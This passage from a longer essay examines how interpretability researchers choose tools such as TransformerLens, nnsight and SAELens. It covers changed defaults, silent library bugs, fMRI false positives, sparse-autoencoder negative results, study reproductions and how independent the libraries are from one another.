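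We can test whether researchers chose libraries for their accuracy by comparing TransformerLens's share of papers across model architectures. Older versions of TransformerLens rewrote every model, so their errors could be larger for some architectures than for others. If researchers chose for accuracy, TransformerLens should have had a smaller share of the papers on the architectures where its errors were larger. The comparison should cover only architectures that the library supported at the time, and it should account for how easily each one loaded, because researchers may also have avoided those that were hard to load. Comparing the libraries' overall popularity with their overall accuracy would tell us little. Four libraries can be ranked in 24 ways, so the two rankings would match perfectly by chance about 4% of the time, and anything short of a perfect match would be inconclusive.

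## What users do when a default changes or an error is found

People who have good reasons for relying on a method should react when something changes its results, while those who only follow their library will tend to accept the change. TransformerLens 3.0 made it possible to tell the two groups apart in April 2026, because it changed a setting that matters for direct logit attribution but not for many other experiments.

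### The new default in TransformerLens

The new loader processes a model's weights only if the user calls enable_compatibility_mode(), which the TransformerLens guide recommends for attribution. Someone who moves an old notebook to the new loader and forgets this call will still get a full set of attributions, but they will differ from the earlier ones.

The loading line in the main TransformerLens notebook processed the weights without any visible sign that it did, so processed weights in older code are almost no evidence that the person who wrote it chose them. The new loader processes weights only if users request it.

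New code that performs direct logit attribution should turn processing back on if users exercise judgement, and leave it off if they act from habit. The test covers a common activity, since TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* describes finding the components most responsible for a behaviour as a very common first step.

A high rate of processing in attribution code would not be enough, because some people may add the call to everything they write. We also need code for which processing makes no difference, such as activation patching on GPT-2. Copying a whole activation from one run into another gives the same recovery with either set of weights, apart from rounding, because the constants that processing moves are the same in both runs and cancel.

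| Attribution code | Patching code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly processed | Mostly raw | Users turn processing on where it matters |
| Mostly raw | Mostly raw | Users accept the new default |
| Mostly processed | Mostly processed | Users copy an example that includes the call, or want the old behaviour back |

Suppose 70% of attribution programs use processed weights and 45% of patching programs do. If habit alone would have produced 45% in both groups, the extra 25 percentage points in the attribution group come from people who chose processed weights because they suit attribution. These people may only have been following the guide, but that is still a reason connected with validity.

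Users could also discover the problem without reading the guide. TravisHaa (2026), in *Add Direct Logit Attribution tool for TransformerBridge*, proposed an attribution function whose tests include a simple sum. With processed weights, the contributions of all the components to John's lead over Mary must add up to the lead itself minus the part that comes from the output bias. For the clean prompt in Nanda's notebook, that is

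4.276 − (2.8995 − 1.6034) = 2.980.

In the toy model from the first section, the correct total is 4 − (−2) = 6, but the raw weights give 4. A researcher whose attributions add up to the wrong total knows that something is missing, even if she has never heard of folding.

### How to count the responses

Nobody appears to have published a count of this kind. It would start with public repositories that began using the new loader after 17 April 2026. A script could pick out those that perform attribution or patching and record whether they call enable_compatibility_mode(). Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the count should check a sample by hand.

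The options in the call also matter, because no_processing=True gives the user the old hook names but keeps the raw weights. Programs that set it therefore belong with the unprocessed ones. Other users may multiply by LayerNorm's learned scale themselves before they apply the output matrix. This deals with the main problem in another way, so a script that searches only for the function's name would wrongly count these users as careless.

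Copied code is probably the biggest difficulty. The quick-start example on the TransformerLens front page loads a model without the call and explains the difference in a note underneath. The full example in the TransformerLens migration guide includes the call. If someone copies either example, we learn only which page they copied from. The maintainers also encourage copying. Their advice in TransformerLens' *Tutorials* for a notebook that includes logit attribution is "Steal liberally from this!"

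The count should therefore treat near-identical snippets as one and use each repository's history. A user who added the call a week after writing the loading line, or wrote a comment explaining it, presumably made a decision. In a tutorial from before the change, on combining their package with TransformerLens, the Tuned Lens developers turn off LayerNorm folding and explain why. Their choice is good evidence of judgement, even though they had a different purpose and so chose against the setting that attribution normally needs.

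Another problem is that the TransformerLens documentation is inconsistent about old hook names. According to the guide to compatibility mode, names such as "hook_resid_pre" become available only after the call that enables the mode. According to the release announcement, they work without that call, and the source code appears to register them as soon as the model loads. A user who believes the guide may make the call just to keep the old names, and get processed weights as a side effect.

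One solution is to count only programs that use the new names listed in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, such as "blocks.0.hook_in". However, people who have learned the new names have probably read more of the documentation, so this sample would overstate how many users know about processing. Reporting the figures with and without the restriction would be better.

Some people will also stay with the old loader. It is deprecated but keeps working throughout version 3, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, and it still processes weights by default. A researcher may keep using it because she wants processed weights or because she never noticed the change. These users need a separate row, because leaving them out could remove some of the most careful people from the sample, and including them with the others would count inertia as judgement.

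TravisHaa's function would complicate the count further because it raises an error if the user has not turned on compatibility mode. If the maintainers release it, everyone who uses it will have to make the call that turns the mode on, whether or not they understand why. This would help users but weaken the test, so the count should either cover only code written before such a release or leave out programs that use the function.

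There may not be enough code yet to detect a difference. Detecting one of 20 percentage points requires about 94 independent repositories in each group, by the calculation used earlier for training cohorts. Version 3.0 was less than six months old at the start of October 2026, and only part of the new code performs attribution.

Even a clear result would be evidence about the setting more than the method. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, a post from 2023, gives evidence that some heads in a four-layer transformer remove what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. If the first head adds 2 points to a word's score and later heads remove them, attribution still assigns the first head 2 points, even when the weights are processed correctly. A researcher who knows this may decide not to use attribution at all, and would then not appear in the count.

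The count could also help show whether tools shape standards. If people who learned the library before April 2026 turn processing on much more often than people who learned it later and do the same kind of work, each group probably still treats the default it learned first as normal. Shared judgement would produce a smaller gap, because the reason for processing is the same for everyone.

### The silent error in Transformers 4.54

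A changed default is at least documented. Many researchers encountered a change that was much harder to see in July 2025, when version 4.54 of Transformers, Hugging Face's software for running models, altered what the layers of Llama and Qwen models return, as an earlier section described.

Suppose a researcher runs 32 prompts together and deletes a layer's output by zeroing the first item the layer returns. Before the update, this deleted the output for all 32 prompts, but afterwards it deletes only the first prompt's output. If deleting the output raises the loss by 1.6 on each prompt, she would measure an average rise of 1.6 / 32 = 0.05 and might conclude that the layer hardly matters.

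According to the NNsight documentation, a GPT-2 layer returns its activations directly, while some parts of a model, such as attention, wrap them in a list-like container. Researchers therefore can't apply one rule everywhere. Taking the first item is valid in both cases, so Python raises no error if a researcher does it when the activations were returned directly.

The release notes would not have helped much. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* describes a large effort to simplify the code, including cutting the standard Llama files to 500 lines. It lists six breaking changes but not the new form of the layer output, which did not affect people who only wanted text from the model.

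Dumas's library nnterp caught the problem on the day of the release because it tests every model when it loads. It checks that each part returns activations of the expected shape, that attention probabilities add up to 1, that changing an activation changes the output, and that skipping a layer doesn't let information flow backwards from later tokens. Dumas doesn't say which check failed, but the shape check seems most likely. nnterp's commands for reading and replacing a layer's output also handle both forms, so its users don't need to know which one a model returns.

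Dumas doesn't say how many experiments the change affected. There appears to be no list of affected studies and no published correction attributed to this change. This is only weak evidence that few studies were affected, because researchers who found the bug before publication would have fixed it without telling anyone, and those who never found it wouldn't have known to publish a correction.

The change could only have affected studies that used Llama or Qwen models through Hugging Face's own code, ran version 4.54 or later, and took the first item of a layer's output. TransformerLens 2 ran its own version of each model, so the change did not reach its users in this way. Someone could search public repositories for programs that meet these conditions, run each one with versions 4.53 and 4.54, and compare the results. Programs that record the exact version they used would be the easiest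 to check.

Users' judgement played little part in this episode. One developer had written a test, and when it failed, people who used his library were protected even if they had never thought about layer outputs. They relied on someone who had checked, which Miller thinks is reasonable. Users of nnsight who wrote their own indexing had no such protection, no matter how many of them there were.

### False positives in brain imaging

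Brain imaging offers a better record of how users respond to reported problems, because researchers surveyed its literature before and after a well-known criticism. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. A common analysis first keeps the voxels whose signal passes a threshold, then tests whether neighbouring voxels that passed form a larger cluster than chance would produce.

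In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested how the three most popular packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, perform this analysis. They took resting scans of 499 healthy people and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. They ran almost three million analyses on randomly drawn groups, testing for an effect of the imaginary task or for a difference between groups. Nobody had done the task and the groups were random, so any significant cluster was a false positive. With a correct method, 5% of the analyses should have contained one.

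In the worst cases, up to 70% of analyses produced a false positive, when only 5% should have. The packages did much worse with a lenient first threshold of p = 0.01 than with a stricter one of p = 0.001. Their calculations were based on the similarity between voxels falling off with distance along a particular bell-shaped curve, but real scans stay similar over longer distances, which makes large clusters more common. A permutation test, which reshuffles the data to see what chance produces and doesn't depend on that curve, mostly stayed close to 5%. Eklund and colleagues also found a bug that had gone unnoticed for 15 years in one of AFNI's programs, and the AFNI developers fixed it in 2015, before the paper came out.

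The case includes both kinds of problem that the first section distinguished. The AFNI bug was a failure of implementation accuracy, and the wrong curve was a failure of method validity. Three independently written packages shared the second failure, so comparing their results with each other could have given researchers false confidence.

The effect of such an error rate on published findings depends on how many of the tested effects are real. Suppose half are real, and a study detects a real effect 80% of the time. If the false-positive rate is 5%, the proportion of positive findings that are false is 0.05 / (0.8 + 0.05), or 6%. If the rate is 70%, the proportion is 0.7 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 47%.

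Eklund and colleagues originally wrote that their results questioned the validity of some 40,000 studies, roughly the whole literature. Newspapers repeated the figure. The researchers soon published a correction that replaced it with "a number of" studies and limited the concern to weakly significant results. Nichols estimated separately that about 3,500 papers, or 9% of the 40,000, had used cluster analysis with the lenient threshold. Many of those may still have reached the right conclusion, since a very strong effect survives a stricter test.

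Robert Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, objected in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (2017) that quoting the worst result from thousands of simulations greatly exaggerated the problem. But they accepted that the assumed curve was generally wrong, replaced it with one that fitted better, and added permutation methods. FSL's developers later tightened their default threshold from about p = 0.01 to about p = 0.001.

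Users changed less. Choong-Wan Woo, Anjali Krishnan and Tor Wager had already surveyed 814 studies from 2010 and 2011 in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses* (2014), and found that the software's default was the largest influence on which threshold people used. Andy Yeung did a similar survey of 388 studies published in 2017, in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (2018). A threshold of 0.001 or stricter appeared in 70.9% of the studies that used SPM, where 0.001 was the default, compared with 37.6% of those that used AFNI and 23.1% of those that used FSL.

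Among studies in Yeung's sample that relied on clusters, 53% used a more lenient threshold than 0.001 or didn't report one, compared with about 61% in Woo and colleagues' survey. Yeung's survey came early, since many papers from 2017 contain analyses finished before the criticism appeared, so the eventual response may have been larger. But everyone faced the same statistical problem, and careful judgement can't easily explain a difference of 48 percentage points between SPM and FSL users, though some of it could reflect differences between the people who choose each package.

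Researchers also kept using the same three packages, which was reasonable because each offered a stricter threshold and a permutation test was available. Data on which packages people used would not, alone, have shown the criticism or the response to it.

If interpretability researchers behave like the brain-imaging researchers in these surveys, most of those who use the new TransformerLens loader will leave processing off, even for attribution. They can redo an analysis more easily, though, because an attribution on GPT-2 takes seconds to repeat if the researcher has published her code. Eklund and colleagues wrote in their correction that poor archiving and data sharing made it unlikely that anyone could redo the problematic brain-imaging analyses.

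### Sparse autoencoders after the negative results

Researchers can also lose confidence in a method even when the code works as intended and no assumption in it turns out to be false. This happened with sparse autoencoders in March 2025, when Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. Nanda and Callum McDougall, who had done much to teach people TransformerLens, were co-authors.

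They tested whether autoencoders help with a practical job, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The test included kinds of prompt that the detector had not seen in training, such as attempts to trick the model into answering. Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's ordinary activations with weights chosen to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The linear probe performed almost perfectly, including on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples well. One that combined about 20 features fit them well but still performed clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Autoencoders trained on chat data closed about half of that gap.

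The team decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. But it also reported that autoencoder features had helped it notice misleading patterns in its datasets.

Other groups had found similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared probes on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or mislabelled examples, where they expected autoencoders to do well. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, who had led the work on pyvene, and colleagues found that prompting a model steered its behaviour better than autoencoder features did.

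One reply is that these tests use autoencoders for the wrong job. A linear probe learns from examples already labelled as harmful or harmless, while an autoencoder finds its features without labels. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that the negative results concern concepts the researcher can already name. A researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for can't train a probe to find it.

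This reply is partly convincing, and it fits the DeepMind team's experience with datasets. But it makes the method harder to test, because there is no list of undiscovered concepts to score it against. Supporters would need to show that, in the same amount of time, people who use autoencoders find more true and surprising things about a model than people who read its outputs or examine the training data.

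Google DeepMind also kept publishing autoencoders. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of them and related networks for its Gemma 3 models. At the start of 2026, many researchers doubted that autoencoders were the best way to detect or control a known concept, but respected researchers, including some of the method's critics, still used them for exploration.

The DeepMind researchers come close to the standard set out earlier for rejecting a method. Their evidence came from labelled prompts rather than from the autoencoders' own output, and they changed their plans even though the tools for training autoencoders were still easy to use. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that tools determine what their users accept. However, these researchers were experts at a large laboratory who could build whatever they needed, so they are not typical of people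 who learned SAELens from a notebook.

It is unknown whether other users followed the argument, because there appears to be no count of papers that used SAELens before and after March 2025. Total downloads would be misleading even if each download represented one person, because Gemma Scope 2 gave researchers new autoencoders to load just when some may have been losing interest. The field could also have grown, so that SAELens gained users while its share of papers fell.

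Counting papers separately by purpose would help show whether researchers responded to the evidence. If they did, the share of papers that rely on autoencoders should have fallen for detection and steering, but could have stayed the same for exploratory work. A similar fall in both groups would look more like a change of fashion. The count should exclude papers from roughly the first six months after the DeepMind results, because researchers had probably chosen the methods for those papers before the results were available.

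TransformerLens's popularity would be even weaker evidence of whether researchers still use autoencoders. Linear probes and autoencoders both need a model's activations, and a researcher can collect them with the same line of code for either method. She could switch from autoencoders to probes and still appear in every count of the library's users.

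## Whether findings survive a change of library or research group

We can't tell whether results are right from how many people use the library that produced them. Repeating a result in different software is a better test, provided the second package doesn't contain the same mistake as the first. Suppose a library has a 5% chance of computing some quantity wrongly (all figures here are invented). If ten papers rely on it, the chance that all ten are wrong for this reason is still 5%. If two groups use libraries that have nothing in common, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.25%. Even then, they would probably get different wrong answers and notice the discrepancy.

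Suppose that both libraries run the same underlying model code, which has a 2% chance of being wrong. If each library's total chance of error is still 5%, the chance that both are wrong is 2.1%. Adding a third library built on the same code only reduces the chance that all three are wrong to 2.0%.

### What each kind of check can reveal

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
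| Rerunning the original code | Wrongly reported numbers, results that depend on a random seed | Mistakes in the code |
| Writing a new experiment in the same library | Mistakes in the original team's script | Mistakes in the library |
| Using another library that runs the same model code | Mistakes in the first library's hooks or weight processing | Mistakes in the model code |
| Using a library with its own model code | Mistakes in either version of the model | A method that measures the wrong thing |
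| Applying a different method to the same model | Conclusions that depend on one method | Assumptions that both methods share |
| Testing the method on a model that runs a known algorithm | A method that gives wrong answers | Problems that arise only in larger or more natural models |

Repeating an analysis in a different library tests whether the method was implemented correctly. To test whether the method itself is valid, researchers need a different method or a model whose workings they already know. In the toy model with component C, any library that computes direct logit attribution correctly would attribute 2 points of John's lead to C, although deleting C changes nothing. Five libraries could all produce this figure, and a researcher who concluded from it that the model needs C would still be wrong.

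### Two studies repeated in Murano

In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues used their package, Murano, to repeat parts of two well-known studies. Murano runs Hugging Face's version of a model through nnterp and nnsight.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, is one of the original studies. It explains how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like Nanda's example about John, Mary and the milk, using 28 attention heads in seven classes. Name movers copy the right name to the output, and negative name movers lower its score. S-inhibition heads keep the name movers from copying the name of the subject, who is the giver.

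The code for all of Wang and colleagues' experiments is in Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, a copy of the library that became TransformerLens. At that stage, TransformerLens ran all GPT-style models with a single implementation of its own, so Murano changed both the hooks and the code that runs the model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues patched heads one at a time from a corrupted prompt, holding the others at their clean values. The three heads that lowered the score most were the name movers from the original study, and the two that raised it most were the negative name movers. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a random ranking would put those three name movers at the top once in 487,344 tries. This is good evidence that two separately written versions of GPT-2 compute these heads in the same way.

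The S-inhibition result held for two of the three name movers. S-inhibition heads are supposed to act on the name movers' queries. When Bayat Makou and colleagues corrupted this path, the score fell as expected for two name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts. For the third, the score rose by 4.9%. Corrupting the path to the name movers' values made no measurable difference, as in the original.

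The exception could come from a mistake in either program, a difference in the prompts, or a difference in what the researchers held fixed. By default, Murano lets some of the effect pass through the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token position separately. Bayat Makou and colleagues do not establish the cause. Running the original code on their prompts would show whether the software is responsible.

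The ablation result described earlier, where averaging out all three name movers failed to lower the score, doesn't necessarily contradict the original either. *200 COP in MI: Techniques, Tooling and Automation*, part of Nanda's list of open problems, describes backup heads, which take over when a main head stops working. In an example from the same task, two other heads compensated strongly after he removed one name mover. If that also happened in Murano, the model normally uses the name movers but can perform the task without them. Measuring every head again after the ablation would test this.

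The second original is about truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction in Llama 2's residual stream that separates true statements from false ones. They gave the model a prompt with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then patched in activations from the same prompt about Toronto. This showed them that activations at the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". They computed the direction from activations there:

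direction = average over true statements − average over false statements.

Adding this direction should make the model treat a false statement as true, and subtracting it should do the reverse. A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means it shifted the model's answers by the full normal gap between true and false statements. The researchers computed the direction from statements about cities and tested it on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

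| Intervention | Original | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Subtracting it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Probes, which only classify statements as true or false, matched less well. Across 24 comparisons, the largest difference in accuracy was 10.53 percentage points.

The intervention results agree closely, but the software was less independent than in the GPT-2 study. The original apparently ran on nnsight, and Marks co-wrote *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which introduced the library. Since Murano also uses nnsight, a bug in nnsight or in Hugging Face's Llama code could have affected both results. The reproduction mainly shows that a second team could follow the published method, write its own script and get nearly the same numbers.

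Reproducing the direction in another library can't show that it represents truth. True statements also tend to be more probable text, so the direction might have tracked probability instead. Marks and Tegmark examined this with new sentences, made by adding "not" to their statements. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for the ordinary city statements but −0.63 for the negated ones, because a model that reads "The city of Paris is not in" still expects "France". They computed the direction from both kinds together, which makes probability a much less plausible explanation.

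### Circuit tracing outside Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic researchers published circuit tracing, a method for graphing the steps a model takes to reach an answer. It relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a model's MLPs from their input. The researchers had studied Anthropic's models, so outsiders could not simply rerun the experiments.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, public code for the method, and tried it on Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Anthropic's researchers had reported that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". Hanna and colleagues found Texas features in Gemma's graph as well. When they multiplied those features by −4 and set features for California to 10 times their original value, the model's top answer changed from "Austin"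 (probability 0.441) to "Sacramento" (0.303). They also reproduced a finding that language and meaning have separate features. When they suppressed Spanish features, the model continued a Spanish sentence in English.

These results extend the original findings to another company's model, but they don't come from an independent group. Two of the four authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, led the original work and, according to Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing*, mentored the other two. The researchers also labelled features by hand and knew which ones they hoped to find.

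The interventions were also strong. Bayat Makou and colleagues added a very large multiple of a California feature to a version of Gemma 2, and it responded to four unrelated prompts by repeating "California" or "Sacramento". If a model answers "Sacramento" after a strong California intervention, that is therefore weaker evidence of a reasoning step than it first seems. The Texas features in the unmodified model's graph are better evidence.

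Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a more independent test. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained its own transcoders on GPT-2 Small and wrote its own code to build the graphs, though it displayed them with Anthropic's public viewer. It chose a task that Michael Hanna and two colleagues had analysed in 2023 with other methods. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. The earlier study had found neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, depending on the year in the prompt.

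Goodfire also found features that favour larger numbers, but its results only partly matched those of the earlier study. The most influential feature for the answer "18" favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 for a war that began in 1790. Another influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Others responded to odd and even numbers or to multiples of five, and had no clear counterpart in the earlier study.

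Some of this mismatch may come from Goodfire's procedure. Goodfire selected features using a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many. Goodfire then picked out the clearest or most interesting features by hand. It also points out that it measured the features with logit attribution, which researchers developed for ordinary model components. A transcoder feature writes to several layers at once, so the technique may not work the same way.

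The study supports the limited claim that an outside team can build the method from its published description and find recognisable features. It also shows why comparing methods is useful, since a team using a second copy of Anthropic's code would probably have found the same features and not learned that an older method describes the task differently. Hanna and colleagues mention another public implementation, by the research group EleutherAI. Comparing its graphs with theirs on the same model would test accuracy, but there appears to be no published comparison.

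### When the score depends on the test

Two accurate programs can also disagree because researchers test a circuit in different ways. A circuit is faithful if the model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit has stopped working normally. One common measure is

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing),

where "circuit" is the model's score with only the circuit intact and "nothing" is its score with everything disabled. Suppose the full model scores 3.5 and the disabled one 0. If a researcher replaces activations outside the circuit with their averages, the circuit might score 3.15, for a faithfulness of 0.9. If she replaces them with activations from another prompt, it might score 1.75, for a faithfulness of only 0.5. These figures are invented, but neither result would require a bug.

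In *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that the faithfulness scores of published circuits were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about how to disable the rest of the model. They concluded that the scores reflected researchers' choices as well as the circuits. Researchers who use the same library's default could therefore agree on a score that a different default would change.

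Since then, researchers have made it easier to compare scores and vary the choices. *MIB*, the 2025 benchmark described earlier, uses common rules to evaluate methods for finding circuits. This prevents each group from choosing its own test, though it doesn't show that the common test is the right one. Murano can replace activations with zeros, averages or values from another run, and *circuit-tracer* offers three kinds of patching. A researcher can now check in a few lines of code whether her conclusion depends on which option she uses.

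Researchers don't always use this option. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their prompts and intervention settings fixed in both reproductions, and acknowledge that they did not systematically test alternatives. The option makes the problem that Miller and colleagues identified easier to detect than it was in 2024, but the problem remains.

### How independent the libraries are

Anthropic's internal tool, Garcon, does not offer a fully independent comparison with TransformerLens. Nanda co-wrote the description of Garcon (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), and its named "probe points" work in much the same way as TransformerLens's hooks.

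TransformerLens and Garcon probably have quite different code. The TransformerLens developers credit Garcon's interface as their inspiration, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that Garcon's implementation was "very tied" to Anthropic's own model code and infrastructure. Garcon ran models on remote servers, often across several processors. A bug in Garcon is therefore unlikely to have passed into TransformerLens. A shared blind spot is more likely, because both tools make the same experiments easy.

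The public libraries have become less independent of one another. nnsight, nnterp and Murano normally run Hugging Face's model code, and TransformerLens 3 now does too. The redesign removed errors that came from rewriting models, but it also removed a check on the model code. When TransformerLens had its own version of each model, agreement with nnsight showed that two separately written versions gave the same result. Agreement now mostly tests the code that reads and replaces activations. The old check was imperfect, because the TransformerLens developers corrected their versions against Hugging Face's and might have copied errors from Hugging Face's code.

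A standard formula expresses how much this kind of overlap matters. Suppose n libraries measure the same quantity, each with an error of variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is

s² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent measurements has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent libraries that would be equally informative:

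m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five libraries with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 · 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding more libraries with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent libraries can never exceed 1/0.5, or 2.

| Correlation between errors | Value of 5 libraries | Value of 20 libraries | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
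| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for interpretability libraries, and it must vary from pair to pair. It is probably high for Murano and nnterp, since one runs on the other. For method validity, it is effectively 1. If direct logit attribution gives a misleading answer, every library that implements it correctly will give the same answer, so using five libraries provides no more evidence that the method is valid than using one.

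Climate scientists have a similar problem, because research centres borrow one another's code and build new models from old ones. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman drew a family tree of climate models based on how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. Models from the same centre, or with a common atmospheric component, tended to fall on neighbouring branches. They concluded that the newest models were not independent of each other or of the previous generation. If ten models predict the same warming but six are closely related, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent models.

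A family tree of interpretability libraries would need a different measure of similarity than a family tree of climate models. Climate models can legitimately produce different results, but correct libraries should all return the same activations for a given model, so researchers would have to compare the libraries' errors. They could run each library on many architectures, record where its output differs from a direct calculation, and see which libraries fail in the same places.

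Such a tree would help a researcher choose a second library only distantly related to her first. An nnsight user would learn little about the model code from nnterp. Penzai, which Daniel Johnson of Google DeepMind published in 2024, would probably be a better choice because it has its own model code and runs on JAX, a Google alternative to PyTorch.

### Laboratories with private tools

If several laboratories with their own tools settled on the same method, network effects from a public library would not explain it well. Shared judgement would be a more likely explanation, but the researchers might also have read the same papers or worked together. Nanda, for example, had worked at Anthropic and was about to join DeepMind when he spoke on AXRP. Miller's condition of social diversity is therefore hard to meet even among competing companies.

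Little public information exists about the private tools. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that Anthropic used Garcon for essentially all its interpretability work, but Anthropic did not release the code. No published study appears to compare any laboratory's private tools with TransformerLens or nnsight, so outsiders can judge them only by the methods in the laboratories' papers.

Those papers do contain one clear case of convergence. By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published work on sparse autoencoders trained on their own models. A shared public library probably didn't cause this. But the groups followed each other's research closely, and their agreement didn't last. In 2025 the Google DeepMind team gave autoencoders lower priority after its negative results, while Anthropic's researchers based circuit tracing on a closely related method.

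In a stronger test, several laboratories would analyse the same behaviour in the same open model, each with its own tools and without seeing the others' results. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as the same finding, because two teams may describe one mechanism in different terms. If they found the same mechanism with different methods, neither shared code nor copying could easily explain the agreement. No laboratories appear to have published such a comparison.
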